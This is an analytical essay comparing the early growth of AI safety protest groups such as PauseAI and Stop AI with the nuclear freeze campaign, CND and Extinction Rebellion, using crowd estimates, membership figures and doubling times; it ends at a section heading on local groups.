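# Early growth of the climate and anti-nuclear movements as benchmarks for AI activism

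## The four movements and the measures used to compare them

AI safety activism is public campaigning, including protest, to slow, pause or ban the development of the most capable AI systems because of the dangers they may pose. It became organised in 2023. Campaigners and donors often compare it with older movements that grew fast, especially the American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze in the 1980s and two climate movements that began in 2018, Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future. People who make this comparison usually want to know whether AI safety activism is small for its age and whether it would matter if it grew.

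In 2026 da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, asked donors for between $300,000 and $3.5 million a year for PauseAI, an international campaign group that had run on less than $600,000 in its first three years. They argue that the number of supporters matters because politicians who privately accept that AI is dangerous do nothing without pressure from voters. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. On this view, a protest shows how many people care and how much. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, disagrees. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published by the online AI publication Transformer, he argues that a broad movement would fall for crude or unworkable proposals and "muddy the policy conversation",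 in which case fast growth would be bad news.

### Founders, demands and tactics

The nuclear freeze campaign began with the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a short document written in 1980 by Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher. In it, she asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft that would carry them. Both sides would stop at the same time, and each could check that the other had done so. Because the demand was short enough to fit on a ballot paper, supporters put freeze resolutions to New England town meetings and to local and state referendums. They also collected signatures, lobbied Congress and held rallies. Nearly all of this was lawful, and much of it was dull committee work.

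Extinction Rebellion chose to break the law from the start. Roger Hallam, Gail Bradbrook and a small group of other British activists launched it in Parliament Square, London, on 31 October 2018. They wanted the government to "tell the truth" by declaring a climate and ecological emergency, cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, and let a citizens' assembly decide the policy. A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who hear evidence before deciding. Extinction Rebellion's members blocked roads and bridges nonviolently and let the police arrest them in large numbers.

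Fridays for Future had started ten weeks earlier, on 20 August 2018, when Greta Thunberg, then 15, sat down alone outside the Swedish parliament in Stockholm instead of going to school. She did this on school days until the general election of 9 September and on Fridays after that. She originally demanded that Sweden bring its emissions into line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Pupils in other countries copied the school strike and made similar demands of their own governments.

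AI safety activism has no single founder or text. Its oldest protest group is PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group's demand has changed more in wording than in substance. For its protest in Brussels that month, PauseAI (2023) called on governments to hold a summit on the risks of AI and impose a pause, arguing that companies in a race would not stop by themselves. Its formal proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would ban training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its statement because some readers took it to mean the pause would be short. The group organises protests, letters and meetings with politicians, and forbids its members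 any illegal activity. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation, so a figure for one may leave out the other.

Stop AI, founded in 2024, goes further in both its demands and its tactics. It wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. One of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, had previously protested for other causes. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts his two-week hunger strike over climate change outside a Miami mayor's offices in 2022 and, two months later, the 28 hours he spent on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

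The newer groups have broader complaints. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain in late 2025. It calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Stop the AI Race, which marched through San Francisco in July 2026, has the narrowest demand. It wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing work on the most advanced models if every other major company credibly does the same, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026). Sloan joined that march but would not have joined one against AI in general.

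Irreplaceable launched in the United States in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to *Freeze AI Now* (2026), a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. Irreplaceable calls for "a say, a stake and a slowdown": public control over where AI is used, an economy that does not serve only the AI companies, and a stop to systems that pose existential risks. Its *Our Plan* starts with building a base in 2026 and aims for binding federal rules by January 2030. Vael Gates founded another American group, Humans in Control (HIC), in January 2026. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate organisation 350.org, has led HIC since August.

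AI safety activism therefore grew partly out of the climate movement it is being compared with. Organisers who learned to campaign on climate now run AI campaigns, and a similar early record may reflect the same people using the same methods. The newer groups also make it harder to decide what to count. Pull The Plug asks for regulation in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the notice for its London march of 5 December 2026. The notice lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres and copyright but does not mention extinction. Counting such marches will make the movement look larger and faster-growing than counting only PauseAI and Stop AI.

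### How people count a crowd

Attendance figures for protests are usually estimates. For a standing crowd, the usual method is to multiply the area it covers by its density. Herbert Jacobs, who taught journalism at Berkeley in the 1960s, worked out rules of thumb that people still use: roughly one person per square metre in a loose crowd and a little over two in a tight one. A full square of 5,000 square metres therefore holds between 5,000 and 12,000 people, depending on how tightly the counter judges they are standing. For a moving march, the counter stands at one spot, counts how many people pass in a minute, and multiplies by the number of minutes the march takes to pass. This misses people who join after that spot or leave before reaching it.

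The source of an estimate matters as much as the method. Organisers want a large number and often have no method. Police count crowds so that they can deploy officers, but they may have reasons to go low, and some forces publish nothing. Researchers and journalists count independently less often, and most small protests never get an independent count. These estimates can differ widely. In October 1995 the US National Park Service put the Million Man March in Washington at 400,000 people. The organisers, who claimed well over a million, threatened to sue. Researchers at Boston University then used aerial photographs to estimate the crowd at about 837,000, with a margin of error of 20%.

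Honest counts of the same protest can differ because they measure different things. In February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched together past the London offices of several AI companies. Transformer reported about 300 people at its peak, while Pull the Plug gave 500 for the whole day, including the assembly that followed. Both figures may be right, because the first is peak attendance, the largest number of people present at one time, and the second includes everyone who came and went. Counting the second way makes the event two-thirds bigger. Da Rui and Fournes use 300 and call the march the largest AI safety protest to date, though they say that groups concerned with present-day harms helped to organise it.

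Turnout figures also depend on how wide an area they cover. About two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco on 20 October 2026, KQED reported, as part of a walkout that Irreplaceable had organised across 50 American cities and college campuses. The same day can therefore be described as two dozen people or as 50 cities. Fridays for Future became known for its combined totals, which add up reports from many local organisers, including any exaggeration in them. A single march will always look small beside such a total, so a fair comparison sets one city against another, or one worldwide day of action against another.

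### Supporters, members and volunteers

Movements also publish figures for people other than street protesters, and the terms they use can be very misleading. A supporter has signed a petition or joined a mailing list or online chat server. A member has formally joined the organization or pays dues. A volunteer regularly gives time. The three groups overlap, but they differ greatly in how much commitment they require and how much they help the campaign.

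PauseAI's supporters vary widely in how much they do. Some use its online tool, Activoice, to send a personalised email to a politician, which takes less than a minute. Others do far more, such as Laiba Rehman, a volunteer profiled in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* in October 2026. Rehman put an astrophysics degree at the University of Leicester on hold, and has since handed out leaflets, run media campaigns, given public talks and helped to organise an emergency protest. A list that counts each of these supporters as one is useless for judging what the group can do. In its 2025 newsletter, PauseAI separately reported over 600 members and over 700 signatories to its statement, but did not define a member. Da Rui and Fournes give the number of paying members only for the French chapter, and they concede that before the first Activoice campaign, PauseAI could not track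 how many people took part in its campaigns.

The distinction became urgent for PauseAI US after an attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in 2026. The suspect had been active on a PauseAI chat server. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Elmore replied that the server was public, global and separate from the channels in which PauseAI US organises, and that the suspect had gone no further towards joining and had never held an official role. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that PauseAI US cannot count everyone on the server as part of its strength.

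The older movements have no clean figures to compare with these. Extinction Rebellion let anyone who accepted its principles act in its name, and Fridays for Future had strikers but no membership roll. Counts of local groups are also hard to compare, because movements have different criteria for a group, and some have none. Under the rules of PauseAI (2026), a local group is an informal gathering that needs approval to be listed on the website, while a chapter must have a core team and a record of sustained campaigns.

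### Start date, doubling time and salience

Whether a movement is small for its age depends on the event chosen as its start, such as a first protest or a founding document, and there is usually more than one candidate. The freeze could date from Forsberg's text of 1980 or from its first national conference in March 1981. Extinction Rebellion's founders had been planning for months before they stood in Parliament Square. PauseAI describes the Brussels protest of 23 May 2023 as its first public action, but an older list of protests by PauseAI includes one outside Google DeepMind in London starting on 19 May and one outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. A difference of a few days hardly matters, but a difference of months does, because young movements can change size several times over within a year. PauseAI's founding and Irreplaceable's launch, two possible start dates, are more than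 three years apart.

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. For example, a group that grows from 100 volunteers to 800 in a year has doubled three times (to 200, 400 and 800), so its doubling time is four months. In general, a quantity that grows from A to B over a period t has a doubling time of t × ln 2 / ln(B/A), where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling time can be used to compare movements of very different sizes, but the comparison can mislead, because growing from two people to 200 takes as many doublings as growing from 10,000 to a million and is much easier.

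Doubling time also assumes a constant growth rate, which real movements tend not to have. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, recalls a first protest with only one other person, then three years of steady growth on what Miller calls an exponential curve. "And then suddenly last week it has all completely changed," Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, a London newspaper report from September. A doubling time calculated across such a change averages two different growth processes and doesn't accurately describe either.

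Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Someone can favour strict limits on AI in a survey and never think about them again, even when voting. Many AI campaigners believe much of the public is in this position. PauseAI's 2025 newsletter quotes Rob Wiblin, who described public opinion on AI as "very negative and just unmobilised as yet". Salience can also rise while a protest group stays unpopular. The public disliked Insulate Britain for blocking major roads to demand better home insulation, but Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, credits Insulate Britain with greatly raising the issue's profile.

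### Three claims in one comparison

*National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable's web page for its October 2026 action, cites the nuclear freeze rally in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982 as a precedent. In the page's account, experts had called the freeze naive, then a vast crowd filled the park, and Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink". The page also says that people "walked out in 1982", although the rally was on a Saturday. This account makes three claims that need separate evidence.

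Head counts can test whether AI safety activism is ahead of, level with or behind the older movements at the same age, within the limits above. Testing whether protest changes what the public believes or how much it cares requires experiments, or polls from before and after, because crowd size doesn't measure public opinion. The same evidence is needed to test the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals win support for its moderates or drive it away.

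The third claim is that governments act because of the movement. In its strongest form, the claim is that no nonviolent campaign fails once more than 3.5 percent of the population takes part. Cause is hard to establish because the same event may both draw people to protest and alarm ministers. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. PauseAI UK then protested at the gates of Downing Street. The same day, Foot reports, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union congress in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of developing AI. She was referring to the people who build the technology, whose warnings had also prompted the protest.

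## Records of the nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1984

### What the campaign inherited

The freeze campaign grew fast partly because older organisations backed it. In December 1979 Forsberg spoke to the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear organisation. The groups behind it already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. In April 1980 her own small institute published her "Call" jointly with three established religious peace groups: the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker body), Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation. Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, also wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984 to win over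 peace groups first, then the big interest groups, then middle America, and to enter elections only after that.

President Lyndon Johnson had suggested a nuclear freeze in the 1960s, and Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, proposed one in 1979 during the Senate's debate on the SALT II arms treaty. By 1981, people were more frightened of nuclear war. Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study based on papers from the Reagan White House, traces the alarm to the last year of Jimmy Carter's presidency. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, SALT II failed in the Senate, and Carter adopted a strategy that allowed for limited nuclear war. Ronald Reagan then pursued the MX missile, the B-1 bomber and a new submarine missile, along with the largest peacetime defence budget in American history, while members of his administration talked openly about fighting a nuclear war.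 Maar thinks these policies explain the campaign's sudden growth better than anything the campaigners did.

Two early advantages affect any comparison of the freeze campaign with other movements at the same age. Counting from the "Call", the campaign had churches, mailing lists and experienced organisers in its first year, and it soon benefited from people's fear of the new president.

### The first votes, 1980 to early 1982

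The freeze first went before voters in November 1980, years earlier than Forsberg and Sommaripa had planned. Randall Kehler, a peace activist who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, led a campaign in western Massachusetts that collected more than 12,000 signatures and put a question on the ballot in three state senate districts. Voters could instruct their state senator to support a resolution asking the president to propose a mutual nuclear freeze to the Soviet Union. The resolution would also ask Congress to move the money saved to civilian use, a request that went further than the "Call".

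Wittner writes that the freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, but the official returns show majorities in 57. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (1980) recorded 41,190 votes for and 22,665 against in Franklin and Hampshire. The state's returns show 33,319 to 22,783 in Berkshire and 20,570 to 20,195 in Hampden. The total was 95,079 to 65,643, or 59 percent in favour. Springfield, the largest of the 62 places, voted no by 178 votes. Another 34,167 voters left the question blank, so slightly under half of those who turned out voted yes. The result was still remarkable for a seven-month-old proposal, especially as Reagan won the presidency the same day. According to Maar, he carried 33 of these communities, 30 of which also backed the freeze.

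The campaign held its first national conference in March 1981 at Georgetown University in Washington. Kehler became national coordinator, and the organisers deliberately put the headquarters in St. Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups that had offered to house it. Activists spent the following year taking resolutions to town meetings, city councils, churches and professional associations.

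Nobody seems to have kept a reliable national count of local groups. The nearest substitute is Wittner's statement that by mid-1982 the campaign had taken root in three-quarters of congressional districts, which would be about 325, with the South lagging. In California, Jo and Nick Seidita started organising among Unitarians in December 1980 after reading a magazine article about the Massachusetts vote. By August 1981 the resulting statewide campaign involved 84 groups, many of which must have existed before it began.

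The campaign became national news in March 1982 through votes at Vermont's town meetings, annual assemblies where residents vote on local business in person. The Burlington Free Press reported an early count of 129 towns in favor the next day, in *129 Towns Back Freeze of Weapons* (1982), and Wittner gives the final count as 159 of 180. The town count doesn't show how few people voted in some places. Colchester approved the freeze by 1,195 to 638, but Pittsfield did so by 43 to 2. The campaign also lost badly in some towns, such as Franklin, which rejected the freeze by 113 to 11.

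### New York, 12 June 1982

The rally of 12 June 1982 was timed for a United Nations special session on disarmament. A broad coalition organised it under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", so the turnout cannot be attributed to the freeze campaign alone. People marched from the UN through midtown Manhattan to Central Park, where Forsberg was among the speakers.

Press estimates of the crowd at the time ranged from 500,000 to 750,000. Time's *Throngs protest nuclear arms* reported that 150,000 people marched past the UN and joined 350,000 more in the park. The New York Times report, *Throngs fill Manhattan to protest nuclear weapons* (Montgomery, 1982), gave a range of 500,000 to 700,000. The Christian Science Monitor's *A potpourri of protesters in New York* (1982) reported that about 750,000 people came into the city for the event. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper,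 printed two figures in one issue. *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally* (Chapman and Kramer, 1982) gave "more than half a million", and a separate article about later arrests gave "more than 700,000". Later accounts give higher figures, with Wittner reporting nearly a million and the New York public radio station WNYC (2015) "as many as one million".

Chapman and Kramer put the Great Lawn, where the rally took place, at 18 acres, or about 73,000 square metres. By Jacobs's rules of thumb, that space holds about 73,000 people standing loosely or 175,000 packed tightly. Any total of half a million must therefore include many people elsewhere in the park and along the route, some of whom never reached the lawn, so it is closer to a count of everyone who took part than to peak attendance in one place. The contemporary range of 500,000 to 750,000 seems the safest to use. Even 500,000 would make this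 the largest political demonstration in the United States up to then. It took place 26 months after the "Call" and 15 months after the first national conference.

Two days later, protesters sat down outside the UN missions of five nuclear powers, and police arrested 1,609 of them. The freeze campaign itself mostly avoided such civil disobedience. It delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions. Signing a petition takes far less effort than traveling to New York, but the petition is better evidence of the campaign's national reach because local groups had collected the signatures across the country.

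### The referendums of autumn 1982

Roughly 18 million people voted on the freeze in autumn 1982, the largest figure in the whole record, and about 60 percent of them voted yes. Wisconsin voted in September. Nine more states, the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties voted around the same time, most of them on 2 November. The freeze won in nine of the ten states and lost only in Arizona. Some accounts give eight wins in nine states because they leave out Wisconsin. Wittner writes that all but three of 37 cities and counties approved the freeze.

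Wittner and Maar both say that the referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. That figure counts all the people in the electorate who lived where the question was on the ballot, including the many who did not vote, so it does not measure support for the freeze.

The margins varied a lot. In Massachusetts, The Harvard Crimson's *Mass Voters Face Referenda Today On* (1982) reported polls above 60 percent and rated the freeze the most likely of the state's five ballot questions to pass. In California, where both sides fought hardest, Proposition 12 passed by only 52 to 48. Supporters had gathered more than 750,000 signatures and spent about $2 million on advertising. Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon appeared in one of their commercials, and Charlton Heston appeared for the other side. Harold Willens, the businessman who paid for much of the campaign, ran it from Los Angeles and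 expected local activists to follow. One of them complained afterwards that the money had not built a network that could produce a hundred letters to a congressman at short notice. This limits what we can learn from the vote, because millions of Californians backed the freeze but hardly any of them had joined an organization.

The federal government campaigned against the referendums while denying that it was doing so. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, and told its members to make speeches against the freeze around the country. Reagan said in November that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that, according to FBI and CIA officials, no evidence showed that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated it.

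The campaign kept gaining endorsements after the vote. By November 1983 it counted more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures among its endorsers. The Catholic bishops and most of the large Protestant churches also backed a freeze by then, as did the AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, which had declined to endorse California's proposition a year earlier. These institutions represented far more people than ever came to a march, but nobody knows how many of those people supported a freeze.

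### Congress, and what the resolution required

In March 1982 Hatfield and Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a freeze resolution in the Senate. In April the Federation of American Scientists, which follows arms policy, suggested that the freeze campaign could become like the anti-abortion movement, with voters punishing any legislator who opposed it. That August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace its freeze resolution with a version Reagan could accept, which endorsed a freeze only at equal and much lower numbers of weapons.

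After the referendums and a Democratic gain of 26 House seats in the same elections, the House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. By then the text required very little. It was not binding, and it asked the United States and the Soviet Union to decide "when and how" to achieve a mutual, verifiable freeze, whereas activists had wanted an immediate halt. An amendment would also have ended any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* notes that local, state and congressional proposals differed somewhat in form but shared the aim of a verifiable freeze. This looseness helped members of Congress vote for the idea with little political risk. Within weeks, Maar points out, Congress authorised money for the MX missile, one of the weapons a freeze would have stopped. The Republican Senate rejected the freeze that autumn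 by 58 to 40.

Maar blames this partly on the campaign's success. Politicians had learned that the word "freeze" was popular and could campaign on it without doing anything about weapons. The House vote is therefore good evidence that the movement had become too big to ignore three years after the "Call", but weak evidence that it could change a defence budget.

### Decline after 1983

The campaign lost ground in 1983 and 1984. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles, which let him make his own promise of safety from nuclear war. In September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for a deal with Moscow. Media coverage fell quickly after 1983. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Walter Mondale, their candidate, did not make arms control a defining issue and lost 49 states.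 Freeze Voter '84, the campaign's electoral arm, had worked to defeat Reagan, but the electoral punishment that the Federation of American Scientists had imagined did not happen.

In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which dated from the 1950s. The combined organisation later became Peace Action, which still exists. A rally in June 1988 shows most clearly how far the movement had shrunk. Like the great rally of 1982, it was held in Central Park during a UN special session on disarmament. Police counted 11,000 marchers leaving the UN and about 60,000 people in the park, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The park crowd was roughly a tenth the size of the one in 1982.

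Some activists thought the press was wrong to read the campaign's quiet as collapse. One argued in an interview for the Boston broadcaster WGBH that people were still working on arms control in churches, schools and local meetings, as they had in 1980 and 1981, when the national media also overlooked them. The comparison is partly right, since the campaign did grow unnoticed in its first year. But growth in 1981 led to votes and crowds within months, and nothing similar followed the quiet of the later 1980s.

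### Britain's membership figures

The freeze campaign left records of votes, signatures and crowd estimates, but it did not leave a long series of paid membership figures, as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) did in Britain. CND wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, and it opposed the American cruise missiles that the British government had agreed to host from 1983. It was more than twenty years old in 1979. It had been a mass movement around 1960 and then shrunk to a few thousand members, so its growth in the 1980s was a revival.

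| Year | National members | Estimates for the autumn demonstration in London |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4,267 | – |
| 1980 | 9,000 | over 80,000 (CND) |
| 1981 | 20,000 | 250,000 (CND) |
| 1982 | 50,000 | – |
| 1983 | 75,000 | just under 100,000 (aerial photographs); 200,000 (police); 400,000 (CND) |
| 1984 | 90,000 | – |
| 1985 | 100,000 to 110,000 | 38,000 (aerial photographs); 70,000 to 80,000 (police); 100,000 (CND) |

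The membership figures for 1979 and from 1983 onwards come mainly from Kate Hudson, a vice-president and former general secretary of CND. Other sources give similar figures. *La Campagne pour le désarmement nucléaire* (Levin 1985) gives about 90,000 registered members, up from barely 4,000 in 1979, and The Independent gives 110,000 for 1985. Membership more than doubled every year from 1979 to 1982. Growth then slowed sharply, and membership rose by a fifth in 1984.

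According to New York Times figures reproduced in *Cycles of Protest in the Post-War British Peace Movement* (Morrison, 1986), CND's national membership rose twentyfold, from 3,500 in 1980 to 70,000 in 1983. The 1980 figure is well below the 9,000 in the table, perhaps because it dates from earlier in the year. CND's income rose nearly nineteenfold over the same period, from $40,000 to $750,000. It would not have grown almost as fast as membership if the new members had existed only on paper. The claim that CND had another 250,000 members in local branches is harder to use, since some of them may also have belonged to the national organisation.

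The size of London crowds is much less certain. Estimates for CND's biggest demonstration, in Hyde Park on 22 October 1983, differ by a factor of about four. CND claims 400,000, while LSE's *What forms of peace activism took place in the UK?* gives about 300,000. Julian Lewis, a political consultant and opponent of CND, commissioned an analysis of aerial photographs that put the crowd at just under 100,000 (Cowton 1985, *CND Rally Numbers Disputed*).

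The most believable figure comes from a police report that was not intended for publication. *Spying on the CND* (Cutcher, 2016), which draws on documents released under freedom of information law, reports that Special Branch, the political section of the police, predicted 50,000 to 70,000 people but afterwards put the crowd at about 200,000. The police had no reason to exaggerate support for CND, and the figure showed that their own forecast had been far too low. In both 1983 and 1985, the aerial count was about half the police count. It may have been lower because Lewis's photographs caught the crowd at one moment, while the police allowed for people arriving and leaving all afternoon.

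Whichever source is used, CND's 1985 demonstration was less than half the size of the one in 1983, while its paid membership rose by at least a third over the same two years. CND's peak was therefore in 1983 by crowd size but in 1985 by membership. Paying members can stay on the list long after they stop attending demonstrations.

Morrison argues that activity declined because members had less reason to expect success once the 1983 election had kept the Conservatives in power and the missiles had started to arrive, and because CND's turn to civil disobedience in late 1982 made taking part more demanding. This explanation fits the shrinking crowds well but the membership figures less well, since membership kept growing for two years after the missiles came. It also grew despite government hostility. In 1983 the defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, set up a unit to counter CND's arguments,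 and MI5, the domestic intelligence service, expanded its surveillance of the organisation under what one of its own officers called political pressure.

### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

Historians still disagree about whether the freeze movement had influence. Wittner and Maar think that it did, as did David Meyer in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990). Maar lists J. Michael Hogan and Christian Peterson among those who argue that it did not, and complains that recent admirers of Reagan mostly leave the movement out.

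The case that the freeze campaign influenced the administration starts with the White House's worry about it. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Red Cavaney, another official, advised against mocking people whose beliefs might have deep moral roots and proposed working through the media instead. James Cicconi, an aide to the chief of staff, thought the administration could not win over any significant part of the movement without borrowing its language. That same month Reagan began to say in public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters that he was with them. In the autumn of 1983, during large protests in America and Europe, Reagan suggested to his secretary of state, George Shultz, that he might go to the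 Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons.

In Wittner's account, the movement also helped bring about a deal through Moscow, by helping to produce a Soviet leader willing to make the concessions Reagan needed. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, often met Western peace campaigners and said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of anti-war movements.

The best argument that protest did not force Reagan into arms agreements is their timing. His administration never negotiated a freeze, and NATO began deploying its new missiles in Europe in November 1983 despite enormous protests. The agreements came after Reagan's landslide re-election, when the American movement was much weaker and had little leverage over him. If protest had been forcing him to make concessions, one would expect them in 1982 or 1983. Two other explanations avoid this problem. Some biographers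 hold that Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons and only needed a Soviet partner. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, credited the arms build-up with breaking the Soviet Union. ZNetwork quotes him as saying that "if we'd listened to all those nuclear freezers", the Cold War would still be going on.

Maar answers the biographers by arguing that Reagan left nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control, so fear of losing votes, rather than his private dislike of the bomb, can explain why the administration's line changed. This is persuasive for 1982 and 1983, the years Maar's documents cover, but it explains less about 1987. Gorbachev's tributes to the peace movement are weaker evidence than they look, since he had good reason to flatter Western campaigners who wanted fewer American missiles. No document that Maar quotes shows Reagan giving up a weapon because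 of the movement. The most secure conclusion is close to that of a history of the 1980s published by Macmillan, which credits the freeze with changing how Americans discussed nuclear weapons and pushing policymakers to be less confrontational.

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range ones. According to History News Network, a website that publishes historians' work, the State Department's Richard Burt told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Most observers at the time thought the offer was meant to be refused, and the Soviet Union did refuse it. But the offer remained open, and in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished both sides' medium-range missiles.

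## Records of Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future, 2018 to 2020

### Extinction Rebellion on the streets of London

Extinction Rebellion had far less institutional backing in its first year than the freeze campaign. It began as one of several campaigns by Rising Up!, a small group of experienced British activists who had come together online in 2016 and attracted little attention. Carvalho and Gardner, in *Extinction Rebellion*, trace the plan to a strategy paper that Roger Hallam wrote in December 2017. Hallam accepted that telling people the truth about climate change might make most of them stop listening, but expected it to frighten 1 to 5 percent into acting. Rising Up! would ask those people to break the law and, if necessary, go to prison. Its members gave talks around Britain from early 2018, but at first recruited few people who were not already activists.

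The campaign got its first wide publicity in the weeks before its launch. On 8 October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published an alarming report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. In mid-October the Guardian columnist George Monbiot mentioned Extinction Rebellion in an article, which the American senator Bernie Sanders shared on Twitter. About 1,000 people came to Parliament Square for the launch on 31 October, and police arrested 15. Hundreds blocked the road outside Parliament, according to Read and Alexander's *Extinction Rebellion*, a book of essays by one of the launch's hosts.

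On 17 November protesters blocked Southwark, Blackfriars, Waterloo, Westminster and Lambeth bridges. The organisers claimed more than 6,000 people took part, according to The Independent's *Extinction rebellion*, and police arrested at least 85. Extinction Rebellion's own running account of the day, *First time in living memory central London's bridges blocked by protest group* (2018), reported about 500 people on Lambeth Bridge. At 500 people per bridge the total would be 2,500, so either the other four bridges were much fuller or the organisers counted everyone who came during the day.

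The April 2019 protests were much larger. For 11 days from 15 April, protesters occupied Parliament Square, Marble Arch, Oxford Circus and Waterloo Bridge, and groups in at least 33 other countries also held protests. *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) reports that police in London made 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people, some of whom went back and were arrested again. The Guardian's *Support for Extinction Rebellion soars after Easter protests* (2019) reported that support for the group in Britain had quadrupled in nine days. That is a doubling time of four and a half days, but it measures at most the growth in supporters, not in active protesters.

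In October the group returned to London for about a fortnight. Police arrested 1,828 people and had charged 164 of them by 22 October, according to AOL's *XR protests cost police more than twice as much as violent crime* (2019). CIR Magazine's *Extinction Rebellion costs counted* gives 1,832 arrests. Policing the protests cost £16 million in April and £21 million in October, but the CIR article mistakenly gives the year's total of £37 million as the cost for October alone.

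| Protest in London | Attendance | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018, launch | about 1,000 | 15 |
| 17 November 2018, five bridges | more than 6,000 (organisers) | at least 85 |
| April 2019, 11 days | thousands, no reliable count | 1,148 |
| October 2019, about two weeks | no reliable count; 20,000 in the group's catering costs | 1,828 |

Arrests are the best-recorded number in this series, but they do not measure crowd size, because they depend on how many protesters are willing to be arrested and how quickly the police move in. In October the police cleared sites faster than in April, and on 14 October they banned Extinction Rebellion's protests across London, which the High Court later ruled unlawful. The 59 percent rise in arrests between April and October therefore does not show that attendance rose by as much, although Carvalho and Gardner believe that the October crowds were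 larger.

The only specific number for October's attendance comes from the group's accounts. According to the BBC's *I gave up a six-figure salary to join Extinction Rebellion*, the group spent about £50,000 on feeding 20,000 activists three meals a day. That is £2.50 a head for the entire fortnight, so 20,000 people probably did not eat there every day. The 20,000 may be the number who came on the busiest day or the total who came at some point.

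### Money

Extinction Rebellion raised about £2.5 million in its first year. The BBC reported more than £2.5 million for 2019 up to the autumn, and Peace News, citing the Financial Times, reported just over £2.5 million for the twelve months to 10 October. Donors who gave £5,000 or more contributed £1.2 million between March and September, including £300,000 from the band Radiohead. Smaller donors gave about £1 million through an online page.

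Donations to Extinction Rebellion rose sharply during protests. The group raised £350,000 around the April action and more than £500,000 in the first ten days of October's, according to Left Foot Forward's *Scale of Extinction Rebellion's fundraising effort revealed* (2019). The October money came from over 8,500 donors, whose median gift was £20. The average was nearly £60 because of a few large gifts, including £50,000 from the financier Christopher Hohn. Andrew Medhurst, the former banker who ran the group's finances, told HuffPost UK in *How Extinction Rebellion Is Funded* that it also raised £100,000 in twelve hours by emailing supporters after police raided a building where it had stored equipment.

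The group spent money almost as fast as it came in. October's protests cost about £1 million. The group also paid living expenses of up to £400 a week to activists who needed the money, a total of £130,000 over the summer. These payments let people with children or mortgages work for the campaign full time, but they also left the organisation dependent on new donations.

### How the local groups spread

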